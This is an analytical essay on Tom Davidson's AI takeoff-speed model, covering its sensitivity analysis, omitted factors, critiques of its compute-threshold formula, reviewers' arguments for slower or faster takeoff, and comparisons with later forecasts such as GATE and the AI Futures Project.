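Epoch also moved each input from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. From the results, Davidson ranked the seven inputs that matter most for takeoff time:

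1. the AGI training requirement
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. the penalty for doing research in parallel
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier it is to automate hardware and software research than the wider economy
6. how strongly the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research
7. how far developers can make up for a smaller training run by letting AI think for longer

An input can rank highly because the model is very sensitive to it, or because Davidson gave it a wide range. The ranges for the top two inputs cover many orders of magnitude, so their position partly reflects how little anyone knew about them.

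Epoch AI calls this a "superficial sensitivity analysis". Varying one input at a time misses how the inputs interact. For example, a gap of eight orders of magnitude is possible if AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP, but not if it needs 10³⁰, because AI would then have reached the 20% threshold at 10²² FLOP, well before 2022. The effect of the gap therefore depends on how much compute AGI needs.

The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* asked how much each input matters on average across all plausible values of the others, and how much each pair of inputs matters in combination. The reviewer also asked how strongly each input correlates with takeoff time across the Monte Carlo runs. That would be a different test because inputs vary together in those runs, so an input could correlate strongly with takeoff time just because it is correlated with the training requirement.

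### What the model leaves out

The Monte Carlo covers uncertainty about the inputs but not about the structure of the model. Davidson accepts several structural limitations.

The model has no separate input for training data or the simulated environments that some systems learn in. If these take a long time to produce, takeoff will be slower. Rising investment and automation would help increase the supply of data as well as compute, but the supply of high-quality data wasn't already doubling every one to three years.

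The model leaves out delays in deployment and assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over move to other work immediately. With realistic delays, early systems would contribute less money and research, and the later stages of takeoff would come more slowly.

Davidson's definition of "readily" includes a one-year condition, which narrows the gap to account for some of the deployment delay. The reviewer doubted that a narrower gap could substitute for a delay. If every improvement takes some minimum time to deploy, software progress can't keep accelerating without limit, but a model with a narrow gap and no delay allows it to.

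Finally, the model assumes that AI improves smoothly as compute and research increase. A sudden jump could carry AI across even a wide gap very quickly. Davidson found the specific arguments for such jumps unconvincing, but he put the chance of a jump around the human range equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace at roughly 6%.

Davidson adjusted the Monte Carlo results by eye to reflect these limitations. He added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year, mostly because of possible jumps, and made takeoff about 30% longer overall because of delays and the work of gathering data. His personal median is still three years, but his range is wider than in the simulations, with a 10th percentile of 0.3 years and a 90th of 20. He described these probabilities as "massively in flux". They allow for ordinary testing and gradual release,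 but not for an unusually large effort to slow down, such as developers delaying deployment by more than six months because they fear a catastrophe.

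## Do the criticisms and later evidence undermine the forecast?

The Full Takeoff Model needs a compute threshold for every level of automation, but users set only the AGI training requirement and the effective FLOP gap. The code calculates each of the other thresholds by dividing the requirement by a power of *u*, the seventh root of the gap. The table compares Davidson's best guesses with a case in which both numbers are a thousand times larger.

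| Tasks AI can automate | Formula | Requirement 10³⁶, gap 10⁴ | Requirement 10³⁹, gap 10⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | requirement | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ |
| 50% | requirement / *u*⁴ | 5 × 10³³ | 10³⁵ |
| 20% | requirement / *u*⁷ | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10% | requirement / *u*^8.5 | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 3.2 × 10³⁰ |
| 5% | requirement / *u*^9.5 | 3.7 × 10³⁰ | 3.2 × 10²⁹ |
| 0% | requirement / *u*^10.5 | 10³⁰ | 3.2 × 10²⁸ |

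The 20% threshold is the same in both cases, but the 5% threshold is more than ten times lower in the second. Wake-up, which happens at 6%, therefore comes about 2.5 years earlier. Entering a more pessimistic estimate for the hardest tasks, and changing nothing else, also makes the easiest tasks easier in the model.

DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar was about the same size as the language model GPT-1 but took roughly 10,000 times more compute to train. Someone could reasonably think that language models will be enough for the first 20% of tasks and that the rest will need training like AlphaStar's. Holding that view is no reason to expect AI to automate the first 5% of tasks sooner.

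Davidson replies that if tasks above the 20% mark are closely bunched in difficulty, tasks below it should, other things equal, be more closely bunched too. By the same logic, a wide spread above the mark suggests a wide spread below it. This inference is reasonable if we know only that tasks vary a lot in difficulty, but not if the new information concerns only the hardest tasks.

If the thresholds below 20% are instead fixed fractions of the 20% threshold, wake-up stays where it was, and takeoff in the second case lasts 11 years instead of about 8.6. When the gap is close to zero, the two versions give nearly the same takeoff time. So in these tests, the formula mainly makes long takeoffs look shorter than they should.

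### Does a slower takeoff mean earlier AGI?

Davidson concluded from the simulations that, in general, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier for a given AGI requirement. A wider gap lowers the 20% threshold, so AI becomes useful, attracts money and starts helping with research sooner.

This is true of the model when only the gap changes. In the world, whatever makes takeoff slow may also change other inputs. For example, if takeoff is slow because firms struggle to fit AI into work that people still partly do, the unautomated tasks would hold back research more, and firms might have little use for systems that are expensive to run.

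We can represent this in the model by widening the gap to 10⁷, lowering the substitution parameter ρ for research from −0.5 to −1.25, and removing the option to let a weaker system think for longer. With ρ at −1.25, automating half of research tasks can multiply research output by at most about 3.5, compared with 8 when ρ is −0.5. These settings slow takeoff and delay AGI, even though the training requirement hasn't changed.

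Davidson's rule therefore holds for one cause of slow takeoff, early useful AI, but can fail for others. The same problem affects his conclusion that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to train. If AI automated the easy tasks quickly and a shortage of good data then delayed the rest, investors might lose interest and spend less. The model can't produce this outcome because it has no input for data and spending never falls after wake-up.

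### Arguments for a later date

In *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, Trent Kannegieter accepts the feedback loop between investment, automation and research but gives five reasons to expect AGI later than Davidson does. Most of them concern when AGI arrives, which can shift by years without changing how long takeoff lasts.

Two of the reasons are technical. Training data might get worse as AI-written text fills the internet and copyright holders withdraw their work. Language models might also lack the abstract reasoning needed for unfamiliar situations, in which case more compute wouldn't be enough. Kannegieter's evidence for this included ARC, a set of visual puzzles on which the best program had scored 31% by November 2023, compared with 84% for people. That evidence is much weaker now, because OpenAI's o3 model scored above 75% on ARC in December 2024. Davidson had replied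 that abstract reasoning might emerge with scale, but agreed that full automation might need new algorithms, for example for memory.

Another argument is about λ, the parameter that sets the penalty for parallel research. Kannegieter cites estimates of 0.02 to 0.13 for machine learning, while the online model uses 0.7. Lowering λ to 0.1 moves full automation from 2040 to 2045 at Davidson's best guesses. Kokotajlo found a delay of two years with the aggressive settings and three with his own.

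Davidson thought some of the apparent penalty for adding researchers in parallel came from rising salaries and from hiring weaker researchers as a field grows. The second cause would not apply to AI, because extra copies are no worse than the first. A severe penalty would also make AGI more useful in one respect, since developers could run fewer copies at much higher speed instead of many in parallel. If λ were much lower, meaning a more severe penalty, the model would match past progress only if returns to research were much higher.

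The economic argument has held up better. Firms will replace a person with a worse AI if the AI is cheap enough. In Kannegieter's example, a trader costs a bank $100,000 a year and brings in $150,000, while a program brings in $140,000 with no salary to pay. The bank should choose the program, even though the trader brings in more. Displaced workers may also end up in less productive jobs. Telephone operators whose work was automated in the twentieth century were ten times more likely than other operators to be in lower-paying occupations a decade later.

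Davidson agreed that his assumptions about output were "aggressive and unrealistic". He thought this mattered little for AI progress unless it delayed wake-up, because the share of output invested in AI matters more than the level of output. He conceded that displaced workers would take time to find new tasks but expected this delay to matter less in AI research than elsewhere. In research, AI tends to take over parts of jobs while the same people carry on with the rest, whereas it might take over a truck driver's whole job.

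The last of the five arguments is that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could destroy the factories of TSMC, which makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Kannegieter estimates that this would set chip technology back about 20 months. The setback would considerably lengthen a three-year takeoff if the invasion happened during it, but would only postpone the start if the invasion happened before.

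Programming illustrates bottlenecks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" (September 2026). Davidson's formula can produce a gap this large, although the figures don't test it. With ρ at −0.5, a 180% increase in coding raises total output by about 30% if coding is roughly 30% of the work behind a release and the other work stays the same.

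The model already assumes that one part of a job can speed up greatly without the whole job speeding up as much, and the figures illustrate this. They can't show how much other work will still slow the job down when AI can also do the testing, reviewing and planning. A count of releases also doesn't measure progress in AI algorithms. Davidson's definition of "readily" gives firms a year to reorganise their work, so output today may understate what AI could readily do.

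### Arguments for a faster takeoff

The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* worried about the opposite error. The model treats a better algorithm as a multiplier on compute, but some inventions give a system new abilities. The reviewer's example was chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Measuring the reduction in compute needed to reach an old benchmark score misses most of the gain from such a technique.

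Better algorithms can also gain more from each increase in scale. Researchers found that performance improved faster with compute for transformers, the design behind modern language models, than for an older design called the LSTM. To match a transformer, an LSTM needed the transformer's compute raised to the power 1.18, with compute measured relative to the point where the two performed equally. Going from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would therefore make the transformer's advantage about 150 times larger than a fixed multiplier implies. The reviewer thought three more improvements of this kind before AGI would make the model's estimate of algorithmic progress wrong by a factor of several million.

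This extrapolates over twelve orders of magnitude from only one design change. But averaging over input values can't remove the error it reveals, because all 10,000 runs multiply hardware by software in the same way.

### How the inputs look now

Davidson's central guess was that software efficiency would grow about 36% a year after wake-up (31% continuously compounded), doubling about every 2.2 years. He started from a measurement of image recognition, where efficiency had doubled every 16 months, and Epoch AI later estimated a doubling time of ten months. If software doubled every ten months throughout takeoff, the simple calculation based on investment alone would give about five years to cross the gap instead of eight.

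More recent work hasn't settled the matter. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) reports that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. His central estimate of the returns to software research is 1.07, close to Davidson's 1.25, but its 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

Compute has a steadier record, and the largest training runs were already growing about as fast as Davidson expected them to after wake-up, once the world had noticed AI's value. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites a doubling time of about six months for training compute since the early 2010s, or 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. Davidson's guesses for chips, prices and the share of computing add up to about 0.54 orders of magnitude a year after wake-up. In his framework, this pace lasts only until one run's share of the world's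 computing reaches its ceiling.

These trends allow a rough check of the bottom row of the threshold table, where AI starts to automate tasks in the wider economy once training runs reach 10³⁰ effective FLOP. Google's PaLM used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022. Four and a half years of doubling every six months would bring the largest run to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026. Six years of software progress since 2020, with a doubling time of 10 to 16 months, would raise that to between 3 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP. This is below the threshold, so on Davidson's best guesses AI should still be unable to automate any tasks outside research.

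That is hard to believe, given how heavily programmers now use these systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the length of task that AI can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. According to figures that Tadepalli uses, this length has doubled every four to seven months on software and research tasks. Perhaps language-model algorithms have improved much faster than image-recognition algorithms did, or the easiest tasks need less compute than the formula implies. AGI may also need much less than 10³⁶ FLOP, in which case Davidson's second set of runs, with its median takeoff of 1.7 years, is the better guide.

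Forecasts of the date have moved the same way. Davidson's main runs had a median of 2043 for full automation of cognitive tasks, and the second set had late 2033. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) puts the central estimates of compute-based models and prediction markets in the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers it cites gives 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than a survey conducted a year before. The researchers surveyed put the full automation of labour at 2116, so answers depend heavily on the definition. Sarma and colleagues also point out that no forecast of AGI has yet reached its date, so the methods have no track record.

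Davidson's later work goes beyond updating the date of his old estimate. He now works at the research group Forethought, where one of his main subjects is the step from broadly human-level AI to superintelligence. In 2025 he and a co-author wrote that AI "may soon fully automate AI R&D".

### What later models changed

Davidson's 2023 model has investment speeding up at "wake-up", when many people recognise AI's potential, whether or not that investment is profitable. He called this a significant weakness. He thought that even after wake-up, firms might capture so little of the value they create that they couldn't raise money for training runs costing much more than $5 billion.

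Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) replaces this assumption. It keeps effective compute and the gradual automation of tasks, but an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximise the value of consumption over time. Building chip factories and other capital too quickly costs extra. Users can assume that displaced workers either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the labour force for good. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the model, thought it showed better than earlier ones how revenue from automation pays for more chip factories.

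The planner in the basic version of *GATE* introduces a different distortion because it knows the future and can invest heavily in AI before AI has proved useful. In an optional setting, investors are uncertain and learn from results. *GATE* still leaves out data and any new tasks that automation creates. It traces output and automation over time but doesn't define a takeoff period, so it gives no single number to compare with the forecast of three years.

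The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that takeoff would last 1.5 years if nobody slows down. As Gan describes it, this takeoff begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, takeoff | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate all of them | About 3 years (median) |
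| Davidson, after AGI | AI matches professionals at practically all cognitive tasks | AI very significantly surpasses people at them | Under 1 year (best guess) |
| AI Futures Project | AI fully automates software engineering | AI dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 1.5 years at full speed |

The third interval probably starts partway through the first and ends at or near the end of the second. The AI Futures Project may therefore expect faster progress than Davidson did, but comparing 1.5 years with three doesn't show that it expects progress to be twice as fast. The starting point also affects Davidson's own forecasts. In his 2023 draft, he gave about a 50% chance that takeoff would last under three years when measured across the whole economy, but only about 30% when measured from 20% to 100% of AI research, because he expected research to pass its 20% mark earlier.

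### From AGI to superintelligence

Davidson guessed that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after AGI, because AGI would make an enormous amount of AI labour available for AI research. He assumed that people wouldn't choose to go slower, although he thought they should.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, start from AI that can do all AI research. They conclude that the returns to software research may be high enough for better software to keep speeding up progress without more chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then model how fast this would happen, using the initial boost from automation, the returns to research, the penalty for parallel work and how far software is from its limits. Both papers leave out the partial automation that took up most of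 the 2023 model.

The returns to software research greatly affect the result. The calculation below assumes that AI does all the research, that working in parallel carries no penalty, that experiments don't limit progress, and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. The lowest and highest values are the ends of Tadepalli's interval.

| Returns to software research | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
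|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.3 times as long | About 300 years |
| 1.07 | 0.96 times as long | About 8 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times as long | About 6 months |
| 2.52 | 0.66 times as long | About 3 months |

Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times more efficient, but it is unknown whether that would be enough for superintelligence. Ten doublings in a year are plausible if returns are one or more and progress starts quickly, but impossible if returns are at the bottom of the interval.

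Tadepalli doubts that efficiency is enough. The usual research formula assumes that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, which implies that some number of first-year students would do better AI research than the person who led the development of the first GPT models. He therefore separates how efficiently AI does research tasks from how many of them it can do, and finds that both must improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. This happens in 49% of his simulations, though progress might still take longer than a year to reach superintelligence. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

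Davidson's model also leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments, which is the subject of a separate dispute. AI researchers must share a fixed stock of chips for their tests, no matter how many researchers there are, and training a new system from scratch takes months. If each run takes four months, only three generations can be trained in a year, even with better ideas.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for both experiments and training runs in the past, so each round of progress could shorten the next. This argument holds if tests of a fixed size remain informative. If researchers can learn what they need only by testing at the scale of the newest systems, and those systems keep growing, the saved compute goes into larger experiments and researchers wait just as long for chips.
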